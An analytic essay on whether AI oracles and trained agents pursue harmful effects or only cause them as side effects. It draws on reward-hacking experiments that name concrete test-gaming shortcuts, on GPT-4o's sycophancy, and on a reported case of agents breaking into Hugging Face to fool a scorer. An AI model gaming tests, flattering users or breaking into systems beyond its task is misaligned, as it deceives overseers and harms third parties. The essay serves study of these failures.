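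The earlier formula for an agent with the aim, *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*, shows how much the oracle adds. Suppose that the old route still works with probability *s* = 0.2, and that the investor would find another by himself only 10% of the time, so *r* = 0.1. His probability of succeeding again is then 0.28. If the oracle's answers raise *r* to 0.875, this rises to 0.9. Removing the oracle's own aims changes neither figure, because the investor supplies the aim and the oracle supplies the routes.

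An oracle's lack of aims still gives some protection. The plan stops when the investor loses interest or the police arrest him, and the oracle won't resist if its builders train it to refuse such questions. The harm also requires an operator who wants it, so if one operator in 1,000 wants to ruin a bank, an oracle without aims helps only that one. An oracle that aimed to ruin the bank could use its answers to all 1,000 to do it.

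### Choosing the best of fifty plans

Most operators don't want to ruin anything. Suppose a bank's treasurer asks the oracle for a plan to raise next year's profits, and 2% of the oracle's plans do this by lending out cash that the bank would need if savers withdrew their money. Even a small run would then ruin the bank. These plans look best to the treasurer because he sees the extra profit but not the added risk.

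If he asks for one plan and adopts it, the chance of harm is 2%. If he asks for 50 independent plans and adopts the one that looks best, he will choose a harmful plan whenever the 50 include at least one. The chance that all 50 are harmless is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of harm is about 64%. With the same oracle, the chance would be 18% for ten plans and 87% for 100.

Nobody intends this harm. The treasurer would drop the plan if someone guaranteed him his profits, and he would still want the profits if someone told him that the bank was going to run short of cash anyway. The shortage is a side effect that he doesn't even foresee, yet his way of choosing made it 32 times as likely.

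The calculation depends on how a plan's harmfulness is related to its appeal. If harmful plans looked as good as the others, choosing among 50 would leave the chance of harm at 2%. If half of them looked better than every harmless plan and the other half looked ordinary, the chance would be about 40%. If harmful plans always looked worse, choosing would make harm almost impossible, which is why it is usually sensible to ask for alternatives. The plans may also not be independent. If the oracle produced 50 variations on a single idea, the treasurer would be little worse off than if he had asked once.

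Harmful plans probably do look better fairly often, because precautions cost money and leaving one out makes a plan look cheaper. But a harmful plan need not look better once the operator learns about the harm. If the oracle added an accurate note to each plan explaining what would happen in a run, the treasurer would discard the harmful plans and the risk would disappear.

Suppose a director of the bank who has secretly bet against its shares uses the same notes to look for a harmful plan to recommend to the board. He has a 64% chance of finding one among 50 plans and a 98% chance among 200, and he could save time by asking for one directly. So notes that protect savers when the treasurer reads them put savers at risk when the director does. They make no difference if the operator reads them and doesn't care either way.

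### What Bostrom and his readers say about operators

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range objectives on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, Bostrom warns that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. He also thinks that the three types could more or less emulate one another. An operator who carries out each of an oracle's plans and then asks for the next has in effect turned it into a genie.

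The guide adds that goal-directedness and oversight are broadly substitutes. The more people direct a machine, the less it needs to direct itself, but either the people or the machine must care about the goal. This seems right, and it means that if an oracle has no aims, its operators supply them, which is good if they are careful and well-meaning.

*From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the same book, lists two drawbacks of oracles. An oracle might give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and it offers limited protection against foolish use. The investor illustrates the first drawback and the treasurer the second. According to the notes, a sovereign might include precautions against foolish use, and no operator could hijack it once it was running, but its builders would have to get it right on the first try. Bostrom therefore doesn't treat oracles as obviously the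 safest type. According to the guide, their ranking becomes less clear once we consider the danger of depending on a single human.

Another reader, in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, takes Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. Bostrom was discussing searches inside a machine, but the treasurer runs one from outside by collecting 50 plans and keeping the most profitable. His search behaves much like a goal of making profits, but not like a goal of ruining the bank, since he would stop as soon as he saw the danger.

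The notes also mention oracles that refuse to answer when they predict disastrous consequences. That could stop the treasurer's harmful plans and the investor's blunt questions. It would work less well if the investor split his question into smaller ones, such as who the bank's largest borrowers are, which other lenders they rely on, and when those loans come due. None of these answers looks disastrous by itself, and a financial journalist might ask for all of them.

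### Whether people notice bad advice

The obvious reply is that an oracle never acts, so a person always has the chance to notice a problem and refuse. Companies that sell AI make a similar argument about their products. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) quotes Paula Goldman, an ethics executive at Salesforce, who wrote that people aren't always rowing the boat but are "very much steering the ship".

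This reply doesn't help with the investor, because he is the person in the loop. It could work for the treasurer if people in his position are good at spotting bad advice, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that they often aren't.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

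On the fifth question, students whose chatbot had always been right switched to its answer 95% of the time. Those whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row still switched 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students felt unsure about that question. The chatbot was no less persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer than for a right one.

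Feedback made a large difference. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed a helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. (These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably in part because later experiments ended on questions that people felt sure about.) People who got no feedback followed the helpful chatbot 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. The treasurer gets no useful feedback either, because a plan that leaves the bank short of cash looks like a success until there is a run.

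The students were also poor judges of why the chatbot gave wrong answers. Those with the always-wrong chatbot could tell that it was often wrong, but they gave almost the same rating to the explanation that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to the explanation that it had instructions to mislead them (5.9). An engineer therefore shouldn't expect to learn from users' impressions whether an oracle is aiming at a harm.

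Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. When nobody was paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

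In some of the experiments, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still below the 27% for people who had the same incentive and no AI. Larger stakes might have done more. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the results don't show how people respond to an AI that is usually right. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked for the answers elsewhere.

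*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and it had been correct in about two-thirds of those. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice, which is only slightly better than overriding at random. Different interfaces changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

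The 39% figure comes from a different task than spotting a hidden risk to a bank, but we can use it to illustrate the treasurer's case. If he notices and discards 39% of the harmful plans, the other 61% still look best to him, and his chance of adopting a harmful plan from a set of 50 falls from 64% to about 46%. Even if he caught 90% of the harmful plans, the chance would be almost 10%, about five times the risk of adopting a single plan without checking it.

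The treasurer's real checks might be worse than the experiments suggest, because he gets to choose which advice to follow. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. If that holds here, he will be least careful with the plan he likes most. His incentives may also discourage checking, because he can blame the oracle if he follows its plan and the bank fails, whereas his colleagues will blame him if he rejects the plan and profits fall.

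Some remedies seem to work. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile or when something prompts them to deliberate, though they like such prompts less. Showing sources can also help people reject wrong answers. Explanations help less reliably, since they can make people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. A bank could apply these findings by having someone other than the treasurer examine the chosen plan and rewarding that person for finding faults.

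Such a check is still limited by what the oracle reports. *Superintelligence 15* considers a machine that describes its planned actions so that people can object. The description has to leave most things out, so people will notice a subtle flaw only if the machine points it out, which it can't do if it can't identify the details that would bother them.

The person may also stop approving the oracle's actions. A commenter in *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* points out that trading algorithms make decisions within fractions of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve them. He expects an oracle's owners to be tempted to let it act by itself, because it would then be far more effective. The treasurer might read every plan at first and later connect the oracle directly to the bank's trading system.

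### The company that deploys the oracle

A company that offers an oracle to millions of people can expect a few of them to be like the investor and many more to be like the treasurer. It might defend itself by saying that it foresees the resulting harm but doesn't intend any of it. *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (Enoch, 2007) argues that this distinction has no intrinsic moral significance when the agent is a state, even if it has some when the agent is a person.

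One of Enoch's tests is whether a question would be appropriate to ask while deciding what to do. A minister choosing between two policies should ask how many people will die under each. It would be strange if she then asked how many of these deaths would help bring about the policy's benefits and how many would merely accompany them. Enoch uses this test to argue against the moral significance of the causal difference between a means and a side effect. He is less sure that it works against the significance of a difference in the agent's state of mind, because it isn't clear what someone still deciding would be asking about her own intentions.

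It is also unclear what it would mean for a state to intend anything. Enoch notes that a state that makes coherent decisions could have mental states if these are defined by what they do, but not if they require experience, since a state such as France presumably has none. He suspects that people often decide that a state is responsible for something and only then attribute an intention to it.

Much of this applies to the company. Its directors decide about whole classes of answers, as ministers decide about policies. If they heard that a new feature would ruin 100 banks, asking whether the failures were a means to the company's profits would sound evasive. It is also hard to say whose intention would count, because the engineers, sales staff and shareholders may all want different things.

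The company's most tempting excuse is that its users did the harm. Enoch briefly considers whether someone making a decision may ask if the bad effect will come about through other people's wrongdoing. He tends to think this question is also inappropriate, especially for a state, but less clearly so than the others. His hesitation seems right for a company. The investor's guilt is a good reason to punish him, but it doesn't make the bank's failure any less likely, and the company could have foreseen that some users would be like him.

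A company can usually decline to act, for example by not releasing an oracle. A government doesn't have that option, because doing nothing about failing banks is still a policy towards its citizens. A company also has no general duty to keep banks solvent. These differences might give it more freedom than a government to ignore harms it has no part in. But they don't help to excuse harms that its own product makes possible, since it could have avoided those by waiting to release the product.

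Enoch's conclusion is about intrinsic significance, so an organisation's aims could still help to predict what it will do. Suppose the company earns more when alarming forecasts bring people back to the oracle. If a regulator bans alarming forecasts about banks, the company has a reason to promote alarming forecasts about insurers instead. If the alarm earned it nothing, it would have no reason to replace the banned forecasts. Whether the failures are a means to the profits is therefore a very good question for the regulator to ask, although it sounded evasive coming from the directors.

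She can look for the answer in the company's accounts and in what it does after the ban, without deciding whether a company has a mind. But she has to avoid attributing an aim to the company only because she already holds it responsible, a habit Enoch suspects people have with states. An aim attributed that way won't help her predict what the company will do next.

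## What happens to intended and unintended effects when conditions change

The argument from robust pursuit predicts that a pursued effect will return by another route if the first is blocked, and that a side effect will stay away once its cause is removed. A regulator who watches what a company does after a ban is relying on this argument. Several experiments and a few real events provide evidence about these predictions, but many of the systems involved kept learning after conditions changed, which makes the results harder to interpret.

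### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) introduced the moved-coin experiments in the video game CoinRun. The agent had always found the coin at the far right of the level, and it kept running there after the coin was moved. It had therefore been pursuing the end of the level, and collecting the coin was a side effect.

The side effect became less reliable once the coin moved, but it didn't disappear. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, apparently because the coin was often in its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In the earlier formula, *s*, the probability that the original link survives the change, was about 0.6. If getting the coin had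 been harmful, the agent would have kept causing that harm in most levels without aiming at it.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The "critic", the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values just before the wall. An engineer who inferred the agent's aim from those estimates would have expected it to stop.

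In another of their experiments, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The earlier calculation rested on the assumption that an agent may give up a harmful means once it no longer needs it. This result suggests that trained agents sometimes keep pursuing the means even then.

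More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

The original experiment separates the two kinds of effect well, because the same agent, with no further training, kept running right but became unreliable at getting the coin. It is weaker evidence that an agent will find another way to produce an effect it pursues. The agent found its way through levels it had never seen, but the researchers didn't block its usual path and leave another open.

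### Closing a rewarded shortcut

More recent experiments study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repair, though it notes that the boundary between them is fuzzy. Designers can close a gap in the environment, but if the reward is flawed, they usually have to change what they reward. Closing a gap blocks one unintended way to earn the reward, while changing the reward can remove the incentive to look for any.

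In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried both repairs on the same model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and scored its programs with an incomplete set of tests. These tests had three known shortcuts. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early in a way that looked like success, or change the test settings. They kept a complete set of tests out of the original training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and less than 10% on the complete one.

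After about 180 training steps, 40% of the model's programs were hacks. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy under different conditions, without telling it what had changed.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to hacking |
|---|---|
| Patched two shortcuts and left the object that equals anything | 61% of programs used it after 60 steps |
| Patched two shortcuts and left the test settings | 54% of programs used them after 60 steps |
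| Patched two shortcuts and left the early exit | 49% of programs used it after 60 steps |
| Scored programs on the complete tests | Fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3% |
| Scored on the complete tests for 80 steps, then went back to the flawed ones | Rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps |
| Gave random scores | Fell to between 4% and 7% |

The first three rows fit the prediction about pursued effects. Beigi and colleagues emphasise that the remaining shortcut accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that uses a patched shortcut fails the tests, so it doesn't count as a hack. Stronger evidence is that each remaining shortcut became more common by itself than all three had been together. Hacking levelled off at about 65% with every shortcut open, so patching two of the three made only a modest difference.

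Changing the reward worked much better, but it didn't return the model to its original state. The model first took 164 steps to reach a hacking rate of 25%, but only 22 after the flawed tests were restored. While it was behaving well, it could still explain, about as often as before, how a sample hack would fool the tests.

The model may have switched to the remaining shortcut because it was trying to pass the tests and looked for whatever still worked, or because training rewarded that shortcut whenever the model happened to use it. The same problem arose with the forecasters whom a company selected by their records, since the selection favoured panicked towns although no forecaster aimed at panic. Beigi and colleagues found that the model got better at explaining the remaining shortcut 12 to 17 training steps before it began to use it more. This slightly favours the first explanation, but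 the model was also learning during those steps. To settle the matter, they would have to stop training, patch a shortcut and see whether the model tried another one when the first failed.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) has the same difficulty. The model could earn a reward by solving programming problems or by rewriting the tests. At first it rewrote the tests, but its own programs failed the rewritten versions. It then tried to solve the problems honestly, earned too little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests with a different strategy. This would look like determination in a person, but training on the reward was changing the model throughout.

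*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates a society that keeps patching its rules after a model finds loopholes in them. In five environments, the model was still finding loopholes after 100 rounds. Exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function, but many patches changed only a rule's wording and left the mechanism behind the exploit in place. When the original route stayed open, the persistence of the harm shows a high *s* but is little evidence of whether the model would have found another route.

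The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward hacking can persist even when the exploit changes form. But two studies that changed conditions after training found much less persistence. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model on maths problems whose prompts leaked the answer. The model learned to copy the leaked answer, and it failed when the researchers removed the leak or replaced it with a wrong answer. If the model was pursuing correct answers, copying was its only way to reach them.

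In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt for two models included a sentence describing a loophole, and the models used the loophole almost every time. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, even though the loophole was still there. The models seem to have cheated in response to the sentence rather than pursuing cheating whenever they could.

Training can therefore reward a behaviour that the system does not robustly pursue afterwards. The models switched between shortcuts most clearly during training, and the fully trained models mostly seemed to have learned habits. However, these models were small, and a more capable one might find a new route that they missed.

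### The flattery of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Nobody at OpenAI had designed it to do this. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, explains that desirable qualities such as trying to be supportive "can have unintended side effects". In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the company admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

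OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in routine tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update.

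The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery was a side effect of what OpenAI was trying to do, but the model may have been using it as a means of winning approval. It could have learned to do this if training rewarded approval and flattery won it. We can't tell from the withdrawal, because restoring the old version removed both the effects of the new reward and any aim it had produced, so the flattery should have subsided in either case. Sunday night's new instructions are a better test, because they left the trained model as it was. OpenAI says they were meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it gives no measurements of how well they worked.

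OpenAI published its longer account on 2 May, four days after it began withdrawing the update, which was too soon to show whether the flattery would recur. OpenAI reported that users again had a model with "more balanced responses". Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, so the old version may also have flattered users. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up data useful, and a later update that gave the data too much weight could bring the flattery back, even if no model had flattery as a goal.

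### Training on approval

Suppose a model does pursue approval, and its developers train it not to flatter. If the argument from robust pursuit is right, the model will look for other ways to please whoever scores it, such as writing longer answers that seem more thorough. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Beigi and others, has some relevant results.

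In one set of results, training a model in one kind of exploitation also increased another. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The models may have learned a general aim of getting high scores, or just a loose habit of taking shortcuts. We can't tell which from these figures, because the researchers hadn't blocked any of the ways to get a high score.

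The paper's more useful results are on mitigation, which used a second model, the Auditor, to detect exploitation. Targeting one way of winning approval did not make the models rely more on the other. When the method was applied to sycophancy, the average length of answers also fell, from 347 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 178. When it was applied to length, sycophancy fell from 72.4% to 42.1%.

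This may be because the method suppressed both problems at once. An Auditor trained to detect one of them was also fairly good at detecting the other, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That explanation fits less well when one of the two problems was code gaming. The Auditor then did little better than guessing, at 0.55 to 0.62, yet training against sycophancy still lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. This is modest evidence that these models weren't replacing one problem behavior with another. The models were still being trained, so the result doesn't show what a finished model would do if its usual way of pleasing people stopped working.

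### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasters are more like an oracle than these models are, because they publish an answer and other people decide what to do about it. A forecast can affect turnout even if the forecaster has no wish to keep anyone at home. In a standard model of voting, a person votes if

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*,

where *P* is the chance she sees of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit to her if her side wins, *D* is her sense of duty and *C* is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers *P*.

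Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this with a survey experiment and then a game that simulated elections. In the survey experiment, 4,151 people saw forecasts. Those who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain that the leader would win than those who saw the expected share of the vote. About one in ten mistook the probability for a vote share. In the game, people voted less as the published probability moved away from 50%, a result that Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* also reports.

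Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect in the game, although they convey much the same information. Changing the format therefore seems to have removed the side effect, and nothing in the game restored it. If the argument is right, we should expect this when nobody is pursuing the effect.

Evidence from real elections is less consistent. Westwood and colleagues describe a study that used a change in voting rules to measure the effect of exit polls in France's overseas territories, and found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower where people voted after the polls had come out. Early announcements of East Coast results in the United States had only small effects on turnout in the West. In field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout, but telling them by postcard had no detectable effect, perhaps because many never read the card.

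On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought the forecast had probably caused the rise in yields. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method to correct the mistake, but new results were also coming in and might have calmed the markets anyway.

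These studies support only the prediction about side effects, and an accuracy-seeking oracle would have little reason to exploit the influence they examine. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts affect the leading candidate more strongly, so a confident forecast may keep some of the leader's supporters at home and become less likely to come true. By contrast, a forecast that a bank will fail can become more likely to come true if it sets off a run.

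### Whether the harm to Hugging Face was a means

In July 2026, AI agents with tools that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helps to show whether the harm to Hugging Face was the agents' end, a means or a side effect.

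Breaking into Hugging Face was mainly a means to a passing score. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would contain clues about how the scorer worked. METR concludes that finding this out, rather than stealing the answers, seems to have been their main motive. The agents had already tried several other ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face when it began to look promising. If someone had shown them how the scorer worked, most of them would have had little reason to break in. They were also mistaken about the check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

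Some of the harm was a side effect. The agents needed access to private data to look for clues, but they gained nothing from the trouble this caused the company or the people the data belonged to. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the shared effort to fool the scorer, and because they tended to help one another.

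An agent should lose interest in a means that doesn't work. One agent that had organised much of the wider effort seemed to lose interest after others found no link between Hugging Face and its task. But METR points out that this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running. Many others stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face then locked out those that remained. The end of the attack is therefore poor evidence that the agents had given up on it.

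METR based its conclusions largely on the agents' written reasoning. There was so much of it that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which were often unreliable. The report covers events only up to 13 July and doesn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### An experiment with oracles

None of this evidence shows what an oracle does when one way of influencing events stops working. The shortcut experiments used models that wrote programs or solved problems, and the models' answers didn't change the facts they were about. Election forecasts do change how people act, but the turnout studies didn't train a forecaster and then vary its opportunities to influence events.

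Researchers could fill this gap with simulated towns like the editor's. They would reward one group of oracles for the accuracy of their published forecasts, which should teach some of them to cause bank runs, and train a second group only to fit records of past events. Both groups would learn from their data that a bank may fail if its largest borrower defaults. But nobody would ask them about such a borrower during training, so they would never be rewarded for causing a default.

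The researchers would then stop training and introduce a deposit guarantee, which blocks the old route to a bank failure. They would ask each oracle about a large borrower first and then about a bank. The bank would have lent heavily to that borrower in half of the towns and nothing in the other half, but the borrower's finances would be the same in both. An oracle that only forecasts has no reason to treat the borrowers differently, while one that still aims at a predictable bank failure has a reason to give a more alarming forecast about the borrower whose default would cause it.

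Such an experiment needn't be large. If the oracles gave alarming forecasts about 20% of the borrowers that mattered to a bank and 10% of the others, about 200 towns of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The oracles in the first group would have to be rewarded for their total accuracy across several questions. Otherwise, they might learn to improve each answer separately and have no reason to use the first answer to make the second more accurate.

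Finally, the researchers would resume training and record how quickly each group began to cause bank failures again. If the first group used the borrower before training resumed, the oracles themselves were pursuing the failures. If it used the borrower only after training resumed, the engineer would have more to fear from her oracle's next update than from the version she had already tested.
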